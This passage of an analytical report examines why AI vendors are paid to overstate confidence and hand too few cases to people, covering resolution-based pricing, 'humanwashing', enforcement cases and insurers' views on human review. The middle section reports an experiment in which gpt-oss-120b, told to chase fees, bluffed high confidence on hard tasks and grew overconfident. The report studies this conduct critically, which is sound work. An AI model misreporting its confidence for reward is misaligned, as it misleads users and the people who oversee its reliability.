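When 60% of tasks are easy, a failure cuts the user's belief that the agent is honest from 50% to 19%. She still delegates again, because even a strategic agent succeeds often enough to be worth the fee. The agent therefore loses nothing by bluffing, however much it cares about the future.

When 40% of tasks are easy, a failure costs the agent its next fee. A hard task fails half the time, so bluffing on one earns the current fee but carries a 50% chance of losing the next. An agent that cares enough about the next fee bluffs on only about 13% of hard tasks in this example. At that rate, after one failure, the user is indifferent between delegating again and not. The agent can't settle on never bluffing, because the user would then excuse every failure, which would make bluffing safe.

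If 35% of tasks are easy, the user loses trust in the agent even after a success, because a high report itself makes her suspicious. If only 30% are easy, she stops delegating altogether. Honest agents lose their fees too, and the user loses the 0.6 per task she would have gained from honest reporting.

In this model, vendors have the most freedom to exaggerate when their customers would stay after a mistake. Customers might stay because the product is very capable or because it would be expensive to replace, although the model doesn't include switching costs.

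### What an admission of doubt is worth

When every strategic agent claims high confidence, only honest agents admit doubt. A single low report therefore convinces the user that the agent is honest, and she will trust its next high report. In the example with 60% easy tasks, a low report raises her belief that the agent is honest from 50% to 100%. A high report followed by a success lowers that belief from 50% to 42%, because strategic agents send more high reports than honest ones do.

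This is the closest the model comes to displayed deferral. The agent gains trust just by reporting doubt, and nothing tests whether the doubt was justified, since the user does the task herself. But the strategic agents in these equilibria don't invent doubts. The patient agent in the second row of the table admits doubt on 87% of hard tasks, bluffs on the rest, and claims high confidence on all the easy ones. Its admissions also raise trust less because strategic agents now make them too. One low report raises the user's belief in its honesty only from 50% to 54%.

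Arghal and colleagues find that a seller can gain by pretending to doubt answers it knows are good, but only under narrow conditions. Hiding competence on easy tasks benefits the seller only if the user treats a report of low confidence as at least as good a sign of an easy task as a report of high confidence. Honest agents make users less likely to read reports this way, because they report high confidence on every easy task.

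Let *q* be the share of agents the user believes to be honest. Suppose strategic agents report high on a fraction *a* of easy tasks and a fraction *b* of hard ones. Low reports are at least as common on easy tasks as on hard ones when:

(1 − *q*) × (1 − *a*) ≥ *q* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *b*)

which rearranges to:

*b* − *a* ≥ *q*/(1 − *q*)

The left side can't exceed 1, so *q* can't exceed one half. If the user thinks 40% of agents are honest, strategic agents must claim high confidence at least 67 percentage points more often on hard tasks than on easy ones. In every equilibrium of this kind, they report low confidence on every easy task and bluff on some hard ones. Strategic agents therefore hide competence only when they also bluff, and only when the user thinks honest agents are a minority.

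In these results, a seller is never merely too cautious, deferring easy cases without ever bluffing on hard ones, because the agent earns its fee only when the user relies on it. A vendor that also charged for the human reviews would have a motive to defer too much, but the theorem does not cover that case.

### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model, gpt-oss-120b, in the agent's role. OpenAI released this open-weight model in 2025, and it is well behind the best models of late 2026. In the prompt, the researchers explained the game, gave the model its true chance of success (85% or 15%) and told it to maximise its fees. They simulated the user with a formula. They varied the user's beliefs and the weight on the current fee to create 100 situations, and collected 3,999 valid answers.

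The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It almost never understated its confidence, reporting high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks. Since the prompt gave the true probabilities, poor self-knowledge can't explain the false reports.

The prompt also told the model that it was "STRATEGIC", and that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. The experiment therefore measures what a model does when it is told to chase fees and allowed to mislead, which is much weaker evidence about how commercial products behave. Arghal and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback could create similar motives unintentionally, but they didn't test that.

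The amount of bluffing depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Across the five prompts with reported rates, the share of hard tasks reported as high ranged from 56% to 86%, and the headline figure comes from the prompt that produced the least bluffing. With that prompt, the model bluffed less than the theory predicts. It bluffed 72% of the time in situations where always bluffing was the only equilibrium. Its stated expectations explain much of the difference, so a model that predicted users more accurately might bluff more. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance at 68% on average. It also expected less than half of the next fee when that fee was guaranteed.

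In a second test, the model answered real multiple-choice mathematics problems twice, once outside the game and once inside it. This time it had to estimate its own chance of being right.

| | Asked plainly | Asked inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers that were right | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Extra confidence on right answers compared with wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |
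| Share right when confidence was 0.90 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, but inflated reports account for only about a third of the increase. The rest came from a fall in accuracy, which Arghal and colleagues could not explain. They tried shortening the game prompt, allowing longer answers and dropping the instruction to reason, but none of these changes removed the fall.

The result in the fourth row is worse for a customer than the doubling. A customer could correct a constant bias by moving the deferral threshold, but here the scores became much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. More than half of the reports inside the game were exactly 1.0.

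### What the misreporting costs

Arghal and colleagues estimated the harm from this behaviour by combining the 56% experiment with their model of the user. A naive user, who believes every report, loses 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent. Of that loss, 71% is information that the reports no longer contain. A user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed could recover only the remainder, about a fifth of the original gain, so teaching customers to be sceptical would help, but not very much.

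If every agent is strategic, a naive user is better off with no agent unless at least 64% of them are highly able. Her loss shrinks as agents become more able, but she still loses 36% of the gain even when all of them are highly able.

These figures are partly theoretical. The experiment recorded only first-round reports, so the calculation assumes that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, where 66% of the naive user's loss occurs. It also applies a high-ability agent's bluffing rates to every agent. When the prompt described the agent as having low ability, the model's bluffing rate on hard tasks was about 11 percentage points lower, so the true loss would be somewhat smaller.

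### Whether reputation can keep sellers honest

Two assumptions make the Confidence Game look harsh. It ends after two rounds, and the agent collects its fee even when it fails.

The limit of two rounds matters less than it seems to, because the second round can stand for everything that comes later, and the agent can put as much weight on it as we like. In the first row of the table, the agent bluffs however much weight it puts on the second round. But two rounds don't give users a chance to watch for patterns. If 40% of tasks are easy, an honest agent has only a 1% chance of going five tasks in a row without admitting doubt, so a user who kept count would soon identify an agent that never admitted it. To pass as honest over a long period, a strategic agent would have to admit doubt roughly as often as an honest one. If users noticed failures, it would do best to admit doubt on the hard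 tasks, which is correct deferral.

In *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025) describe a market with no fixed end, in which reputation does sustain reliability. Vendors buy answers from large AI models and resell them. They can pay to check the answers first, which lowers the rate of hallucinations (false answers presented as true), but customers can't see whether they do. A customer who receives a hallucination recognises it and leaves for good.

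Let *C* be the cost of checking an answer. Checking lowers the chance of a hallucination from *q*₀ to *q*, *V* is what the vendor expects to earn from keeping the customer, and *d* is the weight it puts on the next period compared with this one. The vendor keeps checking as long as:

*C* ≤ *d* × (*q*₀ − *q*) × *V*

If the vendor gives the future no weight, *d* is 0 and it doesn't check its answers. If it gives the future some weight, it checks only if customers pay more than the service costs, because a vendor that makes no profit on a customer loses nothing when the customer leaves. In the paper's numerical example, an unchecked answer is wrong 20% of the time, and spending 0.125 on checking reduces that to 10%. By the paper's formulas, the vendor needs a profit of about 0.19 per answer to keep checking if the next period counts 95% as much as this one, and about 0.54 if it counts 75% as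 much. In the paper's model, checking also increases with the share of customers for whom mistakes are very costly, so products for law and medicine should be more reliable and more expensive.

Vendors in this market also collect their fee for a wrong answer, so the fee can't explain the difference between the two models. Withholding the fee after a failure wouldn't be enough either. In the worked example, an agent that earned 2 only when it succeeded would still expect to earn 1 by bluffing on a hard task, and nothing by admitting doubt. It would need to lose something by failing. If it could decline tasks and paid a penalty for each failure, any penalty between 2 and 18 would lead it to accept the easy tasks and decline the hard ones.

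The two models differ in what customers see and how they react. Iyidogan and Ozkes assume that customers notice every hallucination and never forgive one. In the Confidence Game, the user sees failures on the tasks she delegates but may excuse them as bad luck. In practice, customers may notice less than either model assumes, because a system can mishandle a case without their ever finding out.

Experiments with human buyers suggest that this visibility is crucial. Huck, Lünser and Tyran found that reputation made markets more efficient for experience goods, whose quality buyers discover after the purchase. Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with their own later experiments, in which reputation did little in the market for credence goods. A vendor's reputation for correct deferral probably depends on whether its customers audit the cases that nobody reviewed.

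Using AI buyers doesn't obviously help. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had copies of GPT-5.1 play both sellers and buyers of expert services for 16 rounds. Sellers kept cheating unless their instructions told them to care about others, and buyers focused on prices rather than the incentives those prices gave sellers. Letting buyers recognise sellers had small and inconsistent effects. It often reduced undertreatment slightly but increased overtreatment, much as a vendor might protect its reputation by sending too many cases to reviewers. Buyers knew only their own history with each seller, and everyone knew when the game would end, so public ratings in an open-ended market might work better.

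Competition could be another remedy. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that a user choosing among several biased AI systems can do nearly as well as with one perfectly aligned system, if she evaluates each of them first and picks the best. The proof assumes that some weighted average of the sellers' goals comes close to her own. This is plausible when each seller favours a different drug company, since the biases can cancel out. The assumption fails when every seller cares only about its fee, because then no average of their goals depends on whether the answer is right.

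*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports a more promising result. Human sellers could hand their decisions to a language model and choose its goal, such as their own profit or the total benefit to both sides. When buyers could see the goal, sellers whose models were set to serve buyers' interests won most of the business, and the market did better than one with only human sellers. The improvement disappeared when the goal was hidden. Because the disclosed goal actually governed the model, a selfish seller could copy the signal only by giving up the profits from cheating, as Spence's condition requires. A dishonest vendor would give up no profit by making an unverified statement that its system is honest about its limits.

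## How AI products are advertised and priced

In 2026 Salesforce, which sells business software, launched an AI agent for customer service. It promised that if a customer asks for a human, the agent will pass the conversation and its context to the client company's service team at no charge. Salesforce earns $2 when the agent settles a matter alone and usually nothing when a person takes over, so handovers help sell the product but reduce what Salesforce earns from it.

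### The human in the loop as a selling point

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare talk of a human in the loop to greenwashing, where companies exaggerate how green they are. They use the term "humanwashing" for choosing language that shows an AI system in the best light and omits its possible downsides. They quote a typical definition of "human in the loop" that requires human input only "at some level", and call it practically meaningless.

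Wilson and colleagues argue that the phrase "in the loop" confuses control with information, so that someone who only receives reports can sound like someone in charge. They trace the loop to engineers' diagrams of remotely controlled machines, in which sensors send information to a controller and the controller sends instructions back. A human in that circuit can change what the machine does. A system that decides insurance claims, for example, has no such circuit, because its information comes from many places and the decision doesn't routinely go back to them. In everyday use, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping them informed, normally without expecting them to do anything.

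They accept the phrase for systems that learn from human feedback, since the corrections do return to the machine, but they point out that this feedback isn't designed as oversight. For systems that make decisions, they suggest asking what effect the human has and whether there is evidence of it. If the human has no evident effect, they would call it humanwashing.

*Humanwashing* is an argument rather than a survey. Wilson and colleagues did not count advertisements, and they leave to future work how often people in these jobs override the AI. Gurtu (2026) makes a bolder factual claim in *'Human-in-the-Loop' is the industry's most comfortable lie*, writing that almost every AI vendor's website offers "human-in-the-loop" and that business buyers have learned to look for the phrase before approving a purchase. According to Gurtu, most vendors deliver a dashboard that someone could check in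 theory, attached to a system too fast for anyone to follow. Gurtu gives no count either, and runs Airrived, a company that sells a rival approach to controlling AI agents. As an executive competing for these buyers, Gurtu probably knows what they ask for but is a poor source on the quality of competitors' products.

### What the promises commit vendors to

Pieces Technologies makes software that summarises hospital patients' records. In a press release of 9 August 2023, the company announced a million "autonomously written" summaries and listed "human-in-the-loop supervision" among the methods that kept errors low (Pieces Technologies, 2023). It contractually guaranteed a severe hallucination rate below 0.1%, or fewer than 1,000 per million summaries. Because the guarantee covered results, a hospital could enforce it without knowing how many summaries a person had checked.

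Wisedocs' *AI Medical Summaries*, an undated page from another vendor, recommends having medically trained reviewers check each AI summary because this builds credibility. A customer could audit such a promise by asking who opened each file. But a vendor could keep a promise to look at everything, like System C's in the earlier comparison, while correcting few errors.

Other vendors leave the review to the customer. Abridge, whose software drafts notes from doctor-patient conversations, stresses that clinicians must review each note before filing it, according to the trade publication HIT Consultant. Abridge reports that its checks caught 97% of invented statements in an internal test, compared with 82% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. It also gives clinicians a tool that traces each summary back to the transcript, but doctors must still find the remaining errors, and the hospital pays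 for their time.

Salesforce's promise also depends on the company that buys the agent, because Salesforce commits to attempting a handover and the company has to employ the person who takes over. In Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, Prasad Raje of Salesforce explains that the agent will try to connect a dissatisfied customer with a human representative. If none is available, it opens a case for someone to deal with later.

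Pieces made the most precise of these promises, and it was the one that drew an investigation.

### Enforcement against misleading claims

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces, a healthcare AI company (Office of the Texas Attorney General, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024). At least four major Texas hospitals had been sending Pieces patient data in real time (The HIPAA Journal, *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*). The company had advertised an error rate below 1 in 100,000, and investigators found its accuracy claims "likely inaccurate".

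Pieces denied any wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years, it must explain how it defines and calculates any accuracy figure it advertises, and tell customers about known risks and limitations. Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that the settlement focused only on its hallucination rate. By that account, the settlement did not examine the human supervision the company had also advertised.

In the same month, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, began a series of cases called Operation AI Comply. They targeted a tool for writing fake reviews, a company selling "AI Lawyer" services, and businesses that promised income from AI-run online shops. The lawyer case comes closest to human oversight, but the charges were about how well the product performed, not about a lawyer who was supposed to check its work. According to Morrison Foerster's *FTC Rolls Out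 Targeted AI Enforcement*, the FTC alleged that the company, DoNotPay, had never tested whether its chatbot matched a human lawyer and had not hired or retained any attorneys. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) counts this as the FTC's twelfth case over exaggerated AI claims since 2024, and thinks it may be the first consumer protection case over claims about AI agents or about replacing human employees.

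Presto Automation, which sells a system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants, hid the human workers behind it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what US companies tell investors, found that Presto had falsely claimed its own AI eliminated the need for human order-taking. The vast majority of orders through the version that used this AI needed human intervention. Presto made these claims from September 2022 until at least May 2023, according to the SEC order. This is the "faux automation" that Brennan-Marquez and colleagues described.

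None of these cases centered on a vendor's promise of a reviewer who was missing or ineffective. The closest is the private lawsuit that patients brought against Cigna over the insurer's own process. Still, the law does seem to cover a vendor's promise of this kind. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) reports that the FTC holds claims to business buyers to the same standards as claims to consumers. The FTC has also charged vendors that gave resellers deceptive marketing material. A vendor that promised to review every case and reviewed none would be taking a real legal risk.

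An advertised error rate can be checked against records. The claim that a product has a "human in the loop" is much harder to prove false, since one employee with access to a dashboard may be enough to make it literally true. Enforcement of this kind may therefore push cautious vendors towards vague claims about people and away from precise claims about errors, even though the precise claims would tell a buyer more.

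### How vendors bill for a handover

Sellers of customer-service agents increasingly charge only for conversations the agent resolves. On 14 April 2026, HubSpot switched from charging $1.00 per conversation to $0.50 per resolved conversation. Its agent resolves 65% of conversations, so average revenue per conversation would fall to about 33 cents. HubSpot used to earn $1.00 whether or not a person took over, but now it loses the 50-cent fee when the agent hands a conversation to a person.

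Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* sets out how Intercom, a software company that Salesforce has agreed to buy, charges for its AI agent, Fin. Fin costs $0.99 per resolution. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves after an answer without asking for more help. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for help, Intercom cancels the charge. If Fin says that it has no answer and a member of staff steps in, Intercom earns nothing.

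Intercom has advertised that it charges only when a customer confirms that the answer worked, according to Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*. That may have been true of earlier terms, but Sher states that Intercom now bills when a frustrated customer leaves without asking for help. It can bill even when the customer asked for a person, because the conversation counts as resolved if Fin is set up to collect information before a handover and the customer gives up at that point.

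Salesforce's terms have a similar gap. It promised no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy", but under the rules that Raje gave Martin, the customer has to express the unhappiness. A conversation counts as resolved if it has at least two turns of messages and then goes quiet for two hours, or ten minutes on the phone. When Martin asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje replied that Salesforce has "no visibility into why or what they do next."

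Zendesk has had a stricter rule since 18 May 2026. After 72 hours of silence, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent met the request. Zendesk bills only for conversations that pass and classes the rest as "contained". This should keep Zendesk from billing for many obvious failures. But the model's only input is the text of the conversation, so it could pass a wrong answer that the customer believed.

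| Product and price | Handover to a person | Customer leaves silently after an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fin, $0.99 per resolution (Sher) | Free, unless the buyer scripted it as a step in a procedure | Billed |
| Agentforce Help Agent, $2 per resolution (Martin) | Free, unless the customer's last feedback is positive | Billed |
| Zendesk AI agents, priced by tier (Zendesk) | Free | Billed if a language model judges the request resolved |

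Salesforce also sells an older plan at $2 per conversation, listed in *Agentforce Pricing* beside the price of $2 per resolution. A handover doesn't reduce Salesforce's revenue under the older plan.

### What the fee does to the threshold

Suppose a shop buys an agent on Fin's terms. The shop's staff always give the right answer, at a cost of $5 per conversation, and each wrong answer that nobody corrects costs the shop $40. When the agent is wrong, half the customers ask for more help and reach the staff. The other half leave without saying anything, so for each of them the shop pays the agent's fee and loses $40.

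If the agent has a probability *p* of being right, letting it answer costs the shop on average:

0.99 × *p* + (1 − *p*) × (½ × 5 + ½ × 40.99)

Handing the case over costs $5. The two are equal when *p* is about 82%, so the shop wants a deferral threshold of 82%.

The vendor earns $0.99 when the agent is right, about 50 cents on average when it is wrong, and nothing when it hands the conversation to a human. If the vendor cared only about this month's fees, it would prefer a threshold of zero, meaning the agent would answer even when its answer was certain to be wrong.

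Suppose the shop has 1,000 conversations a month. The agent has a 95% chance of being right on each of 600 of them and a 60% chance on each of the other 400.

| | Hands over the 400 doubtful cases | Answers everything |
|---|---|---|
| Resolutions billed | 585 | 905 |
| Vendor's revenue | $579 | $896 |
| Conversations that reach staff | 415 | 95 |
| Wrong answers nobody corrects | 15 | 95 |
| Shop's total cost | $3,254 | $5,171 |

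The vendor earns $317 more by answering everything, while the shop loses $1,917. The shop may not notice, because the reported resolution rate rises from 58.5% to 90.5% and its staff handle far fewer conversations. The 80 extra uncorrected errors are all in conversations where the customer left without complaining.

Even a vendor paid only for right answers would earn more by answering doubtful cases than by deferring them. If a check like Zendesk's caught every wrong answer, the vendor would bill for 810 resolutions by answering everything and 570 by deferring the doubtful cases. The vendor earns nothing from either a failed attempt or a handover, so it might as well try. If each attempt cost 10 cents to run, the vendor would still gain by answering whenever the agent had more than about a 10% chance of being right. For a vendor paid only for right answers to prefer a threshold of 82%, it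 would have to lose about $4.50 on each wrong answer, whether through a contract penalty or the loss of the customer.

The terms don't show whether any vendor has lowered its threshold to earn more, and some of Intercom's choices suggest that it hasn't. Buyers can write general rules for when Fin must hand over a conversation, and Intercom doesn't charge for those handovers. Sher recommends setting such rules so that frustrated customers reach a person, which reduces Intercom's revenue. A shop that knew its costs could use these rules to make Fin defer more often, although it would still rely on Fin to recognise a doubtful case.

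### When vendors earn money by handing over

Under some of the same contracts, vendors get paid when the AI defers to a person. If a company writes a procedure that ends with Fin passing the customer to a person, Intercom charges $0.99 when Fin completes the procedure, whether or not the case needed a human. If the company puts the same rule in Fin's general escalation settings, Intercom charges nothing for the handoff.

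Fin can also screen potential buyers for a sales team. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin decides that a prospect meets the client company's criteria and routes them to a next step, such as a sales call, and $0.99 when it turns a prospect away. Intercom therefore earns $9 more if Fin lets a borderline prospect through, so the sales staff could end up with too many weak leads.

Salesforce's rules allow something closer to correct deferral. As Martin quotes them, a session can count as resolved even after an escalation if the customer's final feedback is explicitly positive. An agent that recognised its limits and handed over gracefully could still earn Salesforce the $2. But this depends on the customer taking the trouble to leave good feedback, which may reflect the service more than the answer.

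### Whether another pricing model would be better

Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* argues that paying for results aligns the vendor's incentives with the customer's, because Sierra gets paid only when its agent completes a task. Sierra charges nothing for escalations "in most cases". *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), a paper on contracts for AI agents, notes that charging by the amount of text rewards wordiness, while a flat subscription rewards saving money on quality. It proposes tying payment to measurable results, which works only as well as the measurement. Sierra's fee does reward making an agent that can solve more problems, but it also rewards having the agent attempt problems it can't solve.

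Decagon, which sells customer-service agents under both pricing models, prefers to charge for every conversation. In *Pricing the AI Agent Economy* (Jiang, 2024), the company's director of product writes that this removes the incentive to "push partial resolutions or sidestep tough cases". Most of Decagon's customers had chosen per-conversation pricing, partly because it made their bills easier to predict. In the shop example, a vendor charging a flat fee per conversation would earn the same whether its agent deferred some questions or answered them all. But it would also earn the same if the agent deferred every question, at least until the shop cancelled.

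A flat fee removes the pressure to defer too little but creates no pressure to defer correctly. It also suits Decagon, which gets paid even when its agent fails. The commentary *Salesforce’s new prepackaged service agent gets progressive disclosure right* advises buyers who choose outcome pricing to get the definition of a resolution in writing, because vendors may game any measure that determines their pay.

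### Tests that reward guessing

Vendors also advertise their models' scores on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. Many benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model can correctly answer 700 of 1,000 four-option questions and can do no better than chance on the other 300. If it answers "I don't know" to those 300, it scores 70%. If it guesses, it gets about 75 more right and scores about 77.5%, with no penalty for the roughly 225 wrong answers.

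Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this kind of scoring helps explain why models state falsehoods confidently, much as students bluff in exams that don't penalise mistakes. The earlier threshold formula also favours guessing here, because an abstention loses exactly as much as an error, which makes the threshold zero. The resolution fee encourages the same threshold for a similar reason.

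Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, checked four widely used benchmarks and found that none gives any credit for declining to answer. Mislabelled questions make this worse. One audit that Ravikumar cites found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A model that declines to answer a faulty question gets zero, the same as for a wrong answer, but a model that happens to repeat the labeller's mistake gets a point.

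There is some evidence that rewarding only right answers affects behaviour beyond the test. Ravikumar describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which training a model on school mathematics problems made it more likely to invent tools it didn't have, although the training involved no tools. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at abstaining. Both results concern training, though, and a benchmark that companies use only to compare finished models has a less direct influence. Ravikumar also acknowledges that training for honesty has narrowed the gap in products on sale. Companies can therefore resist the incentive, but they may have to accept a lower headline score.

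### Whether users prefer confidence

Users may also prefer a system that doesn't express doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included phrases like the one in the title, people trusted it less and agreed with it less often, but their own answers were more accurate. A vendor that competes on user satisfaction may therefore have a commercial reason to leave out expressions of doubt that help users.

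Such preferences can also affect the models themselves, because many companies train on ratings in which people choose the better of two answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou and colleagues examined data of this kind and found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. A company could therefore unintentionally train its model to express less uncertainty.

Disclaimers have nearly disappeared from chatbots' answers to medical questions. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, looked for statements that the AI was not a doctor or could not replace one. They found such statements in 26.3% of answers from 2022 models and about 1% of answers from 2025 models.

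The counts don't establish whether commercial pressure caused the decline in disclaimers. By the standard of correct deferral, the decline is also a small loss, because a warning attached to every answer displays deference without helping a patient tell a reliable answer from a doubtful one. The better models of 2025 also had less reason to send people to a doctor with simple questions. The decline would matter more if models had also stopped recommending a doctor when they were likely to be wrong, which a count of disclaimers can't measure.

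### Customers who want a person

Some customers don't object when an AI system defers to a person. The research firm Gartner surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023, and 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. Their most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a person. Customers who feel this way won't see a high resolution rate as a benefit.

In early 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and that Klarna was recruiting again so that customers could always speak to a human. Klarna also kept the AI assistant.

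The survey and Klarna's reversal both predate the much more capable agents of late 2026, so demand for human support may have weakened since. Some demand remains, since vendors would otherwise have little reason to advertise free handovers to people. The agent on Salesforce's own help site resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries but did not resolve the other 1.3 million or so.

But a customer insisting on a human doesn't always mean the AI should defer. The customer may want a person for a simple question that the AI would have answered well, while one who trusts a wrong answer never asks. Free handovers on request satisfy the people who complain but don't help the 95 at the shop who stay silent.

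### Which buyers reward which kind of deferral

Visible deferral to humans probably sells best to organisations where one group approves the purchase and another is affected by the results. The business buyers Gurtu describes look for a human in the loop before they sign, and a hospital's purchasing committee can confirm that a product has an approval step far more easily than it can measure how many errors the step catches. Reis and colleagues found no gain in trust when patients read that a doctor had reviewed AI advice, so the promise of human review may reassure the committee more than the patients.

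Buyers who want to save labour, such as restaurant chains and call centres, have the opposite preference, because each handover is work that the software was supposed to remove. Restaurant Dive reported that Presto advertised a later version of its drive-through system as free of "humans-in-the-loop", because contract workers had been able to step in before the AI could finish an order. The new version calls a restaurant worker only when the software detects that it can't complete the order. If that detection works, this is much closer to correct deferral than constant monitoring was. But a buyer who looks only at how rarely staff step in would prefer a system that fails to notice its mistakes.

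The two kinds of buyer can work for the same company. A bank's compliance department may require an agent to have a human reviewer before the bank buys it, and the head of customer service may then judge the agent by how rarely it needs a human. The vendor can satisfy both by including a prominent handover button and setting the agent to defer rarely. The vendor would lose by doing this only if someone at the bank checked the conversations that never reached a person and made the vendor pay for the errors.

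## What insurers ask about human oversight

Insurers have a financial reason to care which cases an AI system hands to a person, because they pay for some of the errors that nobody catches. If they charged more to insure systems that defer badly, vendors and their customers would have a reason to improve those systems. But underwriters, who decide whether to insure a company and on what terms, would first need to tell good deferral from bad.

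### Pricing without loss data

Underwriters normally price a risk from past claims, but AI has produced few. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, surveyed its members' opinions because it had no market data on AI losses. It received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters. Many respondents found the questions difficult, partly because insurers are "remote to insureds' use of AI" and collect little information about it when they sell a policy.

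In one scenario, a professional firm's AI gives a client bad advice. Of those who responded, 89% thought firms managed this risk adequately, although a third didn't know whether firms were testing their AI adequately. No more than 19 people answered these questions, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but some respondents evidently trusted firms to manage the risk without knowing whether their testing was adequate.

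An underwriter without loss data can ask the applicant questions, attach conditions, lower the limit (the most the insurer will pay) or exclude AI altogether. *Insuring the AI age* (Lior and Madhok, 2025), an article published by the insurance broker WTW, describes all four. It summarises a study in which Lior, a law professor, interviewed underwriters, brokers and companies that use AI. Some insurers also compare AI with risks they already know, such as cyberattacks, or keep databases of lawsuits and near misses.

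### Why underwriters favour a human in the loop

According to Lior and Madhok, underwriters generally want a human in the loop for critical decisions because a failure then looks like human error, which ordinary policies readily cover. They may treat a fully autonomous system more like a product that has to be extremely well designed. Some insurers will cover such a system, but often with a lower limit or strict conditions.

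The same preference appears in errors and omissions insurance, which protects professionals when a client claims that bad work cost them money. In September 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association published a report on how generative AI affects this cover. As Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan summarise it, an underwriter may be willing to cover a person's failure to notice a language model's error, but not a loss caused by a fault in the firm's own software.

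Suppose an accounting firm's AI miscalculates a client's tax. If the software files the return by itself, the insurer may call the loss a software fault and refuse to pay. If an accountant approves the return first, the insurer may treat the same error as a professional's failure to catch a mistake and pay, even if the accountant had no realistic chance of spotting it. The firm therefore has a reason to add an approval step even when that step corrects no errors.

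Lior and Madhok report that scholars use the term "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs the blame for a harm but has little or no ability to prevent it.

Insurers prefer this arrangement even though it makes them more likely to pay. An underwriter knows a lot about accountants' mistakes and very little about those of autonomous software. Software faults can also hit many clients at once. Francis-Pike and colleagues describe the resulting disputes over whether a repeated AI error counts as one claim, with a single limit, or as many.

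Human reviewers only partly solve this second problem, because reviewers at different firms may be checking the same model. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 39% of the hidden defects in an AI agent's code. If a model made the same mistake at 1,000 firms and their reviewers did equally well, about 610 firms would still let it through. An underwriter who assumed the reviewers' failures were independent would badly underestimate the chance of a large loss.

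### Questions and conditions about review

Application questions mostly establish whether there is a human reviewer. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a lawyer's presentation to a Lloyd's Market Association forum, suggests asking applicants "Who would be checking the output and what are their qualifications?" Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage* suggests asking whether a human always reviews important decisions or work. The question about qualifications is more useful, because skilled reviewers probably catch more errors. Neither question would reveal how the system chooses cases for review or how many errors the reviewer corrects.

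Some application forms don't ask about human review. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* cites the insurer Philadelphia Indemnity, which asks what share of a company's revenue comes from AI software and services, and whether the company uses generative AI to create original content. The answers help an underwriter judge how much AI a company uses or sells, but not how well anyone supervises that AI.

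An insurer could go further and make human review a condition of cover. Lior and Madhok suggest that underwriters might stipulate that "a human must review AI outputs in high-stakes cases", and warn that a company that broke such a condition could lose its cover. The condition is their own example, and they don't quote a policy that contains it. They also say that professional indemnity policies could exclude unsupervised AI use, and that media liability policies could exclude unreviewed AI content.

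The effect of such a condition would depend on what counts as review. Cigna's doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied, and an insurer that required only a human signature would have to accept reviews that short.

### Exclusions that ignore the reviewer

Many US insurers build their policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. For January 2026, ISO released three endorsements, or policy amendments, on generative AI. Policyholder Pulse identifies them as CG 40 47, CG 40 48 and CG 35 08, and describes them as optional additions to commercial general liability policies. Each insurer chooses whether to add them, so their release did not by itself remove AI from anyone's cover.

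ISO describes the first endorsement as a full exclusion. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* says the new exclusion applies to bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising out of generative AI. According to Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap*, ISO defines generative AI by its ability to create content or responses after training on data. That definition doesn't depend on whether a person checked the output.

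Some insurers exclude much more. Hopkins reproduces an "absolute" exclusion that removes cover for claims arising from any use of AI "by any person or entity", from inadequate AI procedures, and from the insured company's own statements about AI. If customers sued the company for exaggerating its human oversight, it would have no cover. Francis-Pike and colleagues report that the insurer Berkley has added absolute exclusions to three kinds of policy, including errors and omissions.

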